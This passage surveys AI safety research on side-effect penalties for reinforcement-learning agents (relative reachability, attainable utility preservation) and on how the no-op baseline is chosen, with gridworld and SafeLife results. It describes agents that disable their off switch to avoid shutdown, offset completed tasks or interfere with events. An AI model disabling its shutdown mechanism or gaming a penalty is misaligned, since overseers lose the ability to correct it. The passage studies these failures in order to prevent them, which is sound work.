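The agents estimated reachability from experience. At first, each agent treated every state as reachable only from itself. Whenever it saw one state lead to another, it updated the shortest known routes between all the pairs of states that this step connected. But the agents relied on a perfect model of the environment, rather than experience, to predict what a no-op would do. Krakovna and colleagues left removing the need for this model to later work.

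They tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best average hidden score over the last 100 episodes. This favours every penalty, because the hidden score measures the desired behaviour, and a designer who could already measure that would have less need of a penalty. It also makes the failures more convincing, because they occurred at the best of the eight settings.

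The table shows which unwanted behaviour, if any, appeared with unreachability and relative reachability in the three main environments, Sushi, Vase and Box.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | side effect in Box | offsetting in Vase, side effect in Box | side effect in Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | side effect in Box | side effect in Box | side effect in Box |
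| Relative reachability, discounted | interference in Sushi | offsetting in Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | interference in Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | interference in Sushi | offsetting in Vase | none |

### Sushi: stopping a change that would have happened anyway

In Sushi, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square and nothing for touching the dish on the belt, which it should leave for the human to eat. Krakovna and colleagues had to add the goal because, according to the summary post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the original version had no reward and the agents' learning didn't stabilize.

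Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline makes the agent push the dish off the belt. At the start, the agent can reach states in which the dish is whole. Once the human has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any of those states and is penalised for the loss. Pushing the dish off the belt keeps many of them reachable. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference, because the agent lowers its penalty by stopping a change that would have happened without it. Performance was 0 on a scale where 0 corresponds to the unwanted behaviour and 1 is the best possible.

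With the inaction baseline, the human eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. The stepwise baseline works for a similar reason. When the dish is one square from the end, a no-op would also deliver it to the human. With either baseline, the agent performed close to the best possible level under every penalty.

An agent with no penalty scored only 0.8, although it had no reason to care about the dish. The layout of the room probably explains this. In the code that Leike and colleagues published for this version, there are four shortest routes to the goal, each five moves long, and on two of them the agent pushes the dish off the belt. An unpenalised agent can therefore take the dish from the human by accident, so a score below 1 does not by itself show interference in Krakovna and colleagues' sense.

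Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also passes this test, but only because the agent can never restore the exact starting state, with the dish back at the beginning of the belt. The penalty is therefore 1 whatever the agent does, which gives it no reason to save the dish. In more realistic settings, where an agent could sometimes return to the starting state, Krakovna expected the same penalty to cause interference.

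Krakovna and colleagues had no formal definition of interference in 2019, only examples such as this one. In the paper on future tasks, they define it by removing the task reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some other policy then earns more from the remaining side-effect term than the default policy does.

Their illustration has two states, x₀ and x₁, and two actions, a and b. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it permanently to x₁, and b keeps it in x₀. The default policy is always to choose a. If the side-effect term rewards the agent for being able to reach as many states as possible, the agent does best by choosing b, because it can reach both states from x₀. By the definition this is interference, even though b leaves the state unchanged. If the designer had made b the default, staying in x₀ would have been correct behaviour and the incentive to interfere would have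 disappeared. Whether an agent in this environment is interfering therefore depends on which action the designer has chosen to represent doing nothing.

### Vase: undoing the task after collecting the reward

In Vase, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. It should take the vase off the belt and leave it off. An agent with no penalty nearly always does so, with a performance of 0.98, so any failure here comes from the penalty.

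With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent rescues the vase, collects the points and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior, called offsetting, again gave a performance of 0. In the released layout, the agent needs five moves after the rescue to walk around the vase and push it back up onto the belt. The vase breaks two steps later, at step 9, and the agent's world resembles the baseline again for the remaining 11 steps.

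The incentive comes from small differences in distance. One example is the state in which the vase lies broken at the end of the belt and the agent stands just below the belt's second square. In the baseline, the vase has already broken and the agent is still at its starting point, three moves away, so the reachability of this state is 0.99³, or about 0.970. Just after the rescue, the agent needs at least seven moves to get there, because it has to break the vase first, so the reachability is 0.99⁷, or about 0.932. The reachability of this state is therefore about 0.038 lower after the rescue than in the baseline, and similar losses for other broken-vase states enter the average. These losses are small, but the agent has already collected its 50 points and walking carries no penalty, so breaking the vase loses it no reward.

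Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses is the exception. From the baseline, where the vase is broken, the agent can reach only states with a broken vase. After the rescue it can still reach those states by putting the vase back, and with γᵣ = 1 the extra time doesn't matter. The loss is therefore zero, and the agent has nothing to offset. The absolute-value version also counts gains, so it penalises the agent for being able to reach states with an intact vase, which are unreachable from the baseline. This gives the agent a reason to offset the rescue.

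All the penalties with the stepwise baseline also avoid offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, a no-op would leave it there, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by restoring the original course of events. Putting the vase back would also incur an immediate penalty. The agent could never catch up with the vase on the belt to rescue it again, so every state with a safe vase would become unreachable. A comparison after a single no-op could miss harmful effects that appear only later, so researchers use inaction rollouts to extend the comparison further into the future.

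The environment doesn't let the agent catch the vase, partly to fix a flaw in the test. In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Krakovna recalled that agents in the first version repeatedly put the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward. She called the fix "a bit of a hack" and said she had become less enthusiastic about this test. The agent is rewarded for removing the vase, although the designer wants an unbroken vase. A reward for every step on which the vase is intact would give the agent a reason to leave it alone, whatever the baseline. Krakovna had also come to think that some offsetting is desirable, so avoiding all offsetting is less of an advantage than it seemed in 2019.

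The starting-state baseline favours keeping the object on the belt intact. It therefore does well in Vase, where that is the agent's task, and fails in Sushi, where that is interference. The belt moves identically in both environments, so an agent that knew only the transition probabilities couldn't tell which outcome people wanted.

### Box: telling small side effects from large ones

In the Box environment, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it later. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting state exactly.

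Unreachability gives these outcomes the same penalty, and the agent took the short route with all three baselines, as did an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more, because a box stuck there makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. With this measure, the agent took the safer route with all three baselines.

Box tests how the deviation measures differ. It shows little about the no-op, because a no-op leaves the whole room unchanged and so the starting-state and inaction baselines are identical. Differences between the baselines appear in Sushi and Vase.

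### An off switch as a fourth test

Krakovna and colleagues also used an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch. If the agent does nothing, it is shut down.

With the inaction baseline, a relative reachability penalty that counts only losses leads the agent to disable the switch, because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is shut down, and the penalty ignores gains. If the penalty counts gains too, the agent leaves the switch alone, but the penalty can also discourage it from making useful changes.

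Together with the Vase results, this means that no version of relative reachability passes every test with the inaction baseline. With the undiscounted, losses-only version, the agent avoids offsetting but disables the off switch. With the versions that count gains, it leaves the switch alone but puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues didn't test the stepwise baseline in this environment because their method for computing its longer-term effects assumed a deterministic environment, which this one isn't.

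Turner and colleagues also compared the design choices, using separate code. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that the two sets of results were similar, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch environment. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the main findings, although both teams used much the same small grids.

### What the tests assume about the no-op

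The results in Sushi depend on the belt continuing to move during a no-op, as Krakovna and colleagues' model assumes. If "off" instead meant that DeepMind's program received no action at all, the whole room would freeze. The inaction baseline would then be the starting state at every step, and relative reachability would reproduce the interference that this baseline was meant to prevent. The stepwise baseline would be the state just before the agent's last action, so every movement of the belt would count as the agent's effect, including the one that delivers the dish.

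Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines and eight deviation measures, but used the same no-op in every experiment. The main environments are all simple rooms, where an agent that stays put seems an obvious stand-in for one that is off. No environment has an agent for which staying put differs from being off, such as a robot that has to keep its motors running to stay upright.

Without a perfect model of the environment, an agent would have to learn the effects of its no-op, and any errors would affect the penalty. Calculating reachability exactly also quickly becomes unmanageable. MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, a later port of the environment, has 2,401 possible observations, which matches the number of ways to place an agent and an object on a seven-by-seven grid. A table of how reachable each is from every other would have about 5.8 million entries, although walls rule many of them out.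 Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states instead.

They also note that a no-op can be disastrous, as when an agent is driving along a winding road. In her 2019 talk, Krakovna put "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" first on her list of open questions. Two years later, she told AXRP that a no-op action usually defines inaction in toy environments, but that doing nothing is much less well defined in the real world.

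## 2019 to 2020: the no-op in attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the stepwise baseline in 2019. AUP measures side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to do well at other tasks, while relative reachability measures them by the states the agent can no longer reach. The no-op has a more direct role in AUP because the reward formula compares every other action with it.

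Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers write a function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the function when they see a mistake. The correction helps only if the agent can still do well under the corrected function. Designers can redirect a factory robot that went to the wrong place, but a new reward function won't undo the damage if the robot has broken expensive equipment.

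The designers don't know the correct reward function in advance, so they can't tell the agent to preserve its ability to optimize it. Turner and colleagues instead have the agent preserve its ability to optimize a collection of other reward functions, hoping that this also preserves its ability to optimize the correct one. This is plausible because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, sets back every goal that needs a clean factory floor.

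### The formula

The designer supplies the task reward R and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, which can consist of random numbers. The agent never collects these auxiliary rewards. It only learns their Q-values, Qᵢ(s, a), which measure how well it could do at each goal alone after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how far the action moves these values from where the no-op would leave them:

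penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

A penalty of 5 means little if the auxiliary values run into the thousands, so Turner and colleagues divide by the total value available after a no-op:

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ penalty(s, a)/scale(s).

The weight λ loosely expresses how badly the designers think they may have misspecified the task reward.

The no-op therefore enters the formula twice, as the point of comparison and as part of the unit of measurement. Turner and colleagues "assume the existence of a no-op action" for which the agent does nothing, but they give no test for identifying it in a list of actions. Later work makes the same assumption. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, describes a baseline in which the agent outputs something "we would consider" doing nothing, such as an empty string, which leaves the choice to the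 designer. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also subtracts Q(s, ∅) from Q(s, a), but penalises only losses.

Because ∅ is on the action list, an AUP agent can learn Qᵢ(s, ∅) by taking the no-op and observing the result. Krakovna and colleagues' agents needed a perfect model of the environment to predict what a no-op would do. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalty and the agent's own Q-values converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which include repeatedly trying every action, including the no-op, in every state.

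### Three actions and three possible no-ops

A constructed example shows how much the penalised reward depends on which action is labelled the no-op. Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, and one auxiliary reward, and that only the reward on the current step matters. Let λ be 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. The last three rows give the penalised reward for each choice of no-op.

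| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary Q-value | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Task reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Penalised reward if A is the no-op | 0 | **0.233** | −0.035 |
| Penalised reward if B is the no-op | −0.074 | **0.3** | 0.002 |
| Penalised reward if C is the no-op | −0.67 | −0.236 | **0.3** |

With A as the no-op, the scale is 10. Action B's auxiliary value differs from A's by 1, so B's penalised reward is 0.3 − 0.67 × 1/10 = 0.233, and the agent chooses B. With C as the no-op, the scale is 5 and B's auxiliary value differs from C's by 4. B's penalised reward falls to 0.3 − 0.67 × 4/5 = −0.236, and the agent chooses C.

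The actions have the same effects and task rewards in all three cases. But when C is labeled the no-op, the agent gives up half of the auxiliary value it could have kept and incurs no penalty for doing so. Action A, which keeps the most auxiliary value, becomes the worst choice.

The scale adds to the problem. A and C differ by 5, but the penalty for this difference is 0.335 when A is the no-op and 0.67 when C is. A no-op that leaves the agent badly off increases the penalty for every other action. Dropping the scale would remove this asymmetry, but the agent's choice would still depend on which action is labeled the no-op. With λ = 0.1, it would still choose B when A is the no-op and C when C is.

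The penalty for ∅ is zero by construction in every state, whatever ∅ does. If a designer chose "down" as ∅ in a room with a crate, an agent standing directly above the crate could push it down without penalty, even into a corner where it would stay for good.

In an AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan asked Turner why the method compares actions with doing nothing rather than with, say, moving left. Turner answered that an agent that does nothing usually stays able to do the right thing, and that if it doesn't, this is "through no fault of the agent". He suggested that a good no-op policy preserves the agent's ability to pursue goals its designers might give it later, though he didn't think this was a complete account. Unlike the no-input, no-change and switched-off definitions, this criterion selects an action by how useful the agent remains afterwards. Some environments have no such action,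 and Turner gave the example of a branching tree in which the agent has to move forward at every step and every step closes off some options.

Turner and colleagues criticise a rival measure, empowerment, as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Empowerment is the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over what it will observe. AUP does not depend on how the actions are numbered, but it does depend on which action is labelled ∅.

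The scale also depends on how the designer writes the auxiliary rewards. Doubling all of them has no effect, because the penalty and the scale both double, but adding a constant to them changes the result. If the Q-values in the example were 20, 19 and 15 and A were the no-op, the penalty for C would halve and its penalised reward would rise from −0.035 to about 0.13. Turner and colleagues suggest using the penalty of some mild action as the scale. The added constant then cancels out, but the designer has to pick a mild action as well as a no-op.

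### How much an ordinary move costs

In their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues prove a limit on the penalty for changes that the agent can easily reverse. Take any reward function that gives between 0 and 1 in each state. If the agent can always get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the best total rewards available from them differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.996, this is 1 for states one step apart and 1.996 for states two steps apart, while the largest possible total reward is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250.

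In the middle of an empty room with "stay" as the no-op, each of the four moves takes the agent one step from the comparison state. If "up" were the no-op, the other three moves would end two steps from the comparison state, so the limit would nearly double but remain under 1% of the largest possible total. A poor choice of no-op therefore does little harm where the agent can retrace its steps. It matters much more when the supposed no-op, or the action under comparison, does something the agent can't undo.

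### Effects that arrive later

Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. The comparison can therefore miss an effect that would appear only if the agent kept doing nothing. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that will shut down permanently unless it chooses "disable" in one of its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward gives one point for every step in which the agent is not shut down.

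With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at step 1 has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If the agent chooses ∅ at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step 2, and Turner and colleagues put the value at γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The penalty is only 1, because both values describe an agent that avoids shutdown. After division by the scale and multiplication by 0.67, this costs the agent less than 0.003, too little to outweigh a task reward of 1. An agent that really did nothing would shut down and collect no more auxiliary reward, and a comparison with shutdown would give a penalty of 250. (Read literally, the auxiliary reward also pays a point for the step spent waiting. Both Q-values would then be 250, and the one-step penalty would be zero.)

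Turner and colleagues solve this by extending both sides of the comparison with inaction rollouts. The agent uses a model of the environment to predict where it would end up if it took the action and then chose ∅ for several steps, and where it would end up if it chose ∅ throughout. It then compares the auxiliary Q-values at the two end points. In the example, the agent is still running at the end of the first rollout but has shut down by the end of the second, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

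Rollouts make the method somewhat more complex. An agent can't compute them from learned Q-values alone, so it again needs a model. The designer also has to choose how long the agent does nothing in each rollout. Turner and colleagues found that the exact length made little difference in their experiments, as long as the relevant events had time to happen.

Comparing the rollouts at only one later moment can still miss anything that happens after it, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. Their version compares the rollouts at every step and gives later steps less weight. Let V(s) be the best total reward available from state s for some auxiliary goal, and let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. The rollout value of s is

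RV(s) = (1 − γ)[V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I(I(s))) + …],

where the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic environment, the agent can compute it recursively:

RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s)).

The penalty then compares the rollout value of the current state with that of the stepwise baseline state.

Suppose the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Let V be 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken, and let γ be 0.99. An immediate comparison shows no difference, since the vase is still intact either way. The rollout values differ, however. The broken state has a rollout value of 0, the state just before it 0.01, and the state before that 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. If the agent had left the vase off the belt, the rollout value would be 1. The difference is 0.9801, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

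Krakovna and colleagues' printed recursion multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which disagrees with their infinite sum. With the extra factor on the second term, a vase that stayed intact for ever would have a rollout value of about 0.01 instead of 1.

Choosing the wrong no-op also matters more in a longer rollout. If "left" is the no-op, the baseline in a one-step comparison is moving one square left and then pursuing the auxiliary goal. In a rollout, the baseline is walking left repeatedly and breaking whatever is in the way. The agent then compares its other actions with a baseline that includes any such damage.

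### Removing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The action list in each was up, down, left, right and ∅.

| Environment | Task | What the agent should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Options | reach a goal | pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | reach a goal | bumping into a person who paces back and forth |
| Correction | reach a goal | disabling its off switch |
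| Offset | rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | putting the vase back afterwards |
| Interference | reach a goal | blocking a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent earned one point for the task, and a hidden score deducted two points for the unwanted behaviour. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. In Correction, the agent shut down after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless it disabled the switch. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal scored −1, so the best outcome was to fail the task and score zero.

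Each of 30 auxiliary reward functions assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A model-free agent learned the auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 episodes, taking random actions for the first 4,000. It used the one-step comparison. The full AUP agent used the same Q-values, but it had a perfect model, planned nine steps ahead and used inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues then varied the full agent's design choices one at a time.

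| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP that counts only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with the one-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
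| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

An agent with no penalty passes Offset and Interference, so the penalties cause the failures in those two columns. The inaction baseline led to offsetting, and the starting-state baseline led to interference, as in Krakovna and colleagues' tests.

Correction is the hardest test for the penalties. The one-step version fails for the reason given in the shutdown example, and Turner and colleagues explain the starting-state version's failure the same way. At the start of the episode, the agent can still disable the switch, so its auxiliary values are already high, and disabling the switch barely changes them. The version that counts only losses does not penalise the gain from staying on, and neither did losses-only relative reachability in the earlier off-switch test. Turner and colleagues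 penalise gains as well because an agent that becomes harder to switch off also becomes harder to correct.

The one-step and starting-state agents leave the switch alone when λ is above 1, but only because the penalty then outweighs the reward for reaching any goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so all the auxiliary Q-values for that action are zero. The penalty therefore equals the scale, and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at λ = 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1.

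The discount factor also needed tuning. With a low γ, the auxiliary Q-values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent receives a large penalty just for moving. Values above 0.996 made the Q-values harder to learn. The number of auxiliary rewards mattered less, and five random ones were enough in Options.

AUP does better than relative reachability in the table, but the two agents differ in several ways. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and AUP's way of counting changes.

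Krakovna and colleagues tested attainable utility separately from the baselines, and their results partly support that expectation. In Sushi, Vase and Box, attainable utility passed and failed the same tests as discounted relative reachability, except that in Vase with the inaction baseline, the loss-only version of attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting. They attribute this to Q-values that hadn't settled. In these small rooms, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between the two measures.

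Turner and colleagues varied the baseline, the deviation measure, the rollouts, γ, λ and the number of auxiliary rewards, but never the no-op. In these rooms, their results therefore support comparing each action with staying put, but they don't show how the method behaves when the no-op is a poor choice.

### AUP in SafeLife

The gridworlds have only dozens of states each, while SafeLife has billions. An agent could never learn the Q-values of a reward function that gave each of these states its own random number. For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues therefore generated the auxiliary reward from what the agent saw:

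1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps and stored images of the board.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learned to compress each image into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward.
3. Over the next million steps, another network learned the Q-values for this reward.
4. The agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

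This version averages the differences |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary rewards, using the one-step comparison without rollouts. It does not divide the penalty by the agent's total auxiliary value, so the no-op appears only once in the penalty, and values of λ are not comparable with those in the gridworlds.

In the three tasks whose names begin with "append", the agent earns points for maintaining grey cells in marked places. In the fourth, prune-still-easy, it earns points for removing red cells. The task reward ignores existing green patterns, but a hidden side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been if the board had evolved by itself. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about four.

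For most tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight boards and trained five agents on each set. They tested each agent on the boards it had trained on. The table compares AUP with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | higher than PPO | 28% |
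| prune-still-easy | about the same | about 75% |
| append-still (more green cells) | lower than PPO | 63% |
| append-spawn (new yellow cells appear at random) | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. In append-still, its episodes also took longer, at about 780 steps compared with 472 for PPO. The higher rewards in two tasks are surprising because the penalty contains no information about the task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may usefully guide learning, but they didn't establish how.

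The size of the reduction is less certain than the table suggests. In separate runs on append-still-easy with the same default settings, AUP's side-effect score was 2.19, or 52% of PPO's 4.25, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Turner and colleagues note that AUP's performance seems to depend on which boards the generator produces. When every episode used a new board, a version with a 16-number encoding scored 3.95 to PPO's 5.04 and earned almost the same reward. This improvement is smaller, but it doesn't depend on having seen the boards before.

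A simpler method, called Naive, penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This is effectively a starting-state baseline, so it doesn't need a no-op. In prune-still-easy and append-still, where nothing changes unless the agent intervenes, the Naive agent caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. In append-spawn, where new cells keep appearing, it wandered and usually earned no reward. The no-op is therefore most useful as a baseline on boards that change by themselves.

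Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the values in a shrunken image. It had little effect in prune-still-easy. They contradict themselves about append-spawn, first reporting that this version did "extremely poorly" and then that it matched AUP on reward and cut PPO's side effects by 48%.

### A large penalty and the retreat to the no-op

An agent can always avoid the penalty by choosing ∅. Turner and colleagues therefore raised λ slowly. If the penalty for side effects is too large early in training, the agent settles on doing nothing before it has learned a careful way to do the task. Their results for append-still-easy show the effect of increasing the final value of λ.

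| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At λ = 5, the agent stopped moving and left every green pattern alone. This failure was safe only because the no-op was safe on these boards. If the designers had defined ∅ as "move left", moving left would have carried no penalty in any state. A heavily penalized agent could then have circled the wrap-around board forever, disturbing patterns along the way.

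Even the ordinary no-op can do harm in SafeLife, because the agent freezes the cells around it. An agent that chooses ∅ beside a pattern that would otherwise change can distort the pattern and still receive zero penalty. The damage would affect the hidden score, which compares the result with a board that evolved naturally. Three of the four tasks were static, so this difference had little chance to appear in them.

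Performance worsened with more auxiliary rewards, which surprised Turner and colleagues after their gridworld results. With two, the agent earned 29.6 points and had a side-effect score of 2.42. With four, its reward fell to 9.6 and its side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, it earned only 0.2 points but had a side-effect score of 1.27. The penalty formula averages over the auxiliary rewards, so a heavier penalty isn't the obvious explanation. The test may also be weak evidence about the benefit of varied goals. By default, the encoder produced a single number, so the additional auxiliary rewards would have been copies or multiples of the first.

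Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no no-op action and leave this problem to later work. Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023) address it in *Standing Still Is Not an Option* with four AUP baselines that don't require a no-op.

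## 2019 to 2026: when doing nothing is a poor point of comparison

In some environments the no-op is easy to identify but has terrible consequences. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing causes a crash. A penalty that compares each action with the no-op does not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

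### Comparing a driver with a crash

This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how the penalty goes wrong. Suppose the agent's prospects at other tasks are worth 10 points while the car is on the road and the coffee is upright, 9 after a spill and 1 after a crash. The last three columns give the penalty under different rules.

| What happens | Prospects | No-op baseline, losses only | No-op baseline, gains and losses | Road-following baseline, gains and losses |
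|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays on the road, coffee upright | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Car stays on the road, coffee spilled | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| No-op, car crashes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If only losses count, none of the three outcomes has a penalty. If gains count too, as in attainable utility preservation (AUP), careful driving has the highest penalty and the crash has none. Spilling the coffee while staying on the road lowers the penalty, because it leaves the agent slightly closer to where a crash would have left it.

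The result depends on how long the agent does nothing. A no-op that lasts a fifteenth of a second rarely causes a crash if the agent can steer right afterwards, so a one-step comparison might still detect the coffee. In an inaction rollout, the agent never steers again, and the car leaves the road at the next bend.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without relying on the task. For example, a rule about lanes doesn't apply to an agent that flies a helicopter or carries a pan of hot oil.

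A designer could get such a baseline for the car by treating a lane-keeping system as part of the environment, so that the no-op keeps the car on the road.

Lindner and colleagues make a similar argument about driving on a highway. They expect the problem wherever a task needs continuous control, and they consider it unsolved. The inaction baseline, which assumes the agent has done nothing since the start of the episode, doesn't always help either. If the agent takes over a moving car from a person, doing nothing from the first step would lead to a crash. An expert could write a safe policy to use as the baseline, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

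Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should represent a safe policy. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues instead intend it to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good, so that the agent isn't held responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. This works well for the dish on the conveyor belt, which the human would eat with or without the agent. It works less well on the winding road, because without the agent the car would be parked or a person would be steering it, so a crash isn't the default in that sense.

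### Closing the door behind you

In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with a no-op. This baseline gives the agent no reason to offset its earlier effects, such as by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, they instead recommended comparing the agent with inaction since the start of the episode, because an agent sometimes ought to undo its effects.

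In their example, an agent has to go to the store, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The table shows the total penalty for each of two plans, counting only whether the vase ends up broken and giving that difference a weight of 1.

| Plan | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction since the start, compared at the end |
|---|---|---|
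| Open the door and leave it open | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door and close it again | 1, or 2 if gains count | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout from that moment ends with the vase broken. After that, a no-op would leave the door open, so walking away adds nothing to the penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty also counts gains, closing the door increases it, because the vase survives when a no-op would have let it break. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

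Krakovna gave a driving example in the same year. A car has to accelerate along a straight road to reach its destination. Once it is moving, a no-op keeps it at a constant speed, so it runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, even if it brakes later. From then on, a no-op would lead to the collision, so braking may incur a further penalty.

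Krakovna described this as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo any effect, but whether the agent should undo one depends on the purpose of the task. The agent may undo opening the door, which is only a means of getting to the store, but it shouldn't undo saving the vase from the belt, which is the purpose of the other task.

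Krakovna proposed allowing offsetting and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer would compare the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, and would reward all states in which the task remains done, such as those with an intact vase. If rewards are rare, the designer could instead restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline would start with the vase already safe.

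With the inaction baseline, the penalty depends on the number of steps since the start as well as on the current state and action. This is a practical drawback because standard learning methods assume that rewards don't depend on such history. Krakovna suggested drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction sequence, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a full run of the agent's policy with a run of inaction. The second method needs a complete model of the environment, whereas rollouts of inaction need only a model of what the no-op does.

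Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of the states that earn it.
- Many tasks have no state in which they are finished, because the agent earns reward at various points along the way.
- An agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

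They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This would protect the unbroken vase in the vase task and let the agent close the door on the shopping trip. They don't yet know how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal state.

Readers who discussed Krakovna's proposal suggested other baselines. One was to train a simple policy that behaves normally and use it in place of the no-op at each step. For the driver, such a policy might stay on the road and stop at red lights. Another was to compare each possible next state with the present one, so that hitting the pedestrian would count as a larger change than braking. The objection was that a running agent can still avoid being shut down, so letting anyone switch it off would count as a very large change.

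Armstrong observes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that a no-op also stops only the agent, not any other system the agent has started. One commenter there noted that rollouts make the winding road problem worse, because the agent can be penalized every time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash. If gains are counted, the earlier numbers give a total penalty of 180 for driving carefully around 20 bends.

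### Agents that hardly dare to move

An inaction baseline can also make an agent too passive. Lindner and colleagues consider environments so sensitive that almost any action changes what happens later, as when a robot's movements eventually alter the weather. The future after any action then differs greatly from the future after a no-op, so the agent incurs a large penalty for acting at all. A designer can lower the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent acts, but by then the penalty may be too weak to prevent serious damage.

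A constructed example shows that there may be no good value of λ. Suppose an agent can complete a task carefully for 3 points or take a shortcut that breaks a vase for 4 points. Any movement changes the weather, which counts as a deviation of 5, and breaking the vase adds 1. The agent's total reward is

- 0 for doing nothing,
- 3 − 5λ for the careful route,
- 4 − 6λ for the shortcut.

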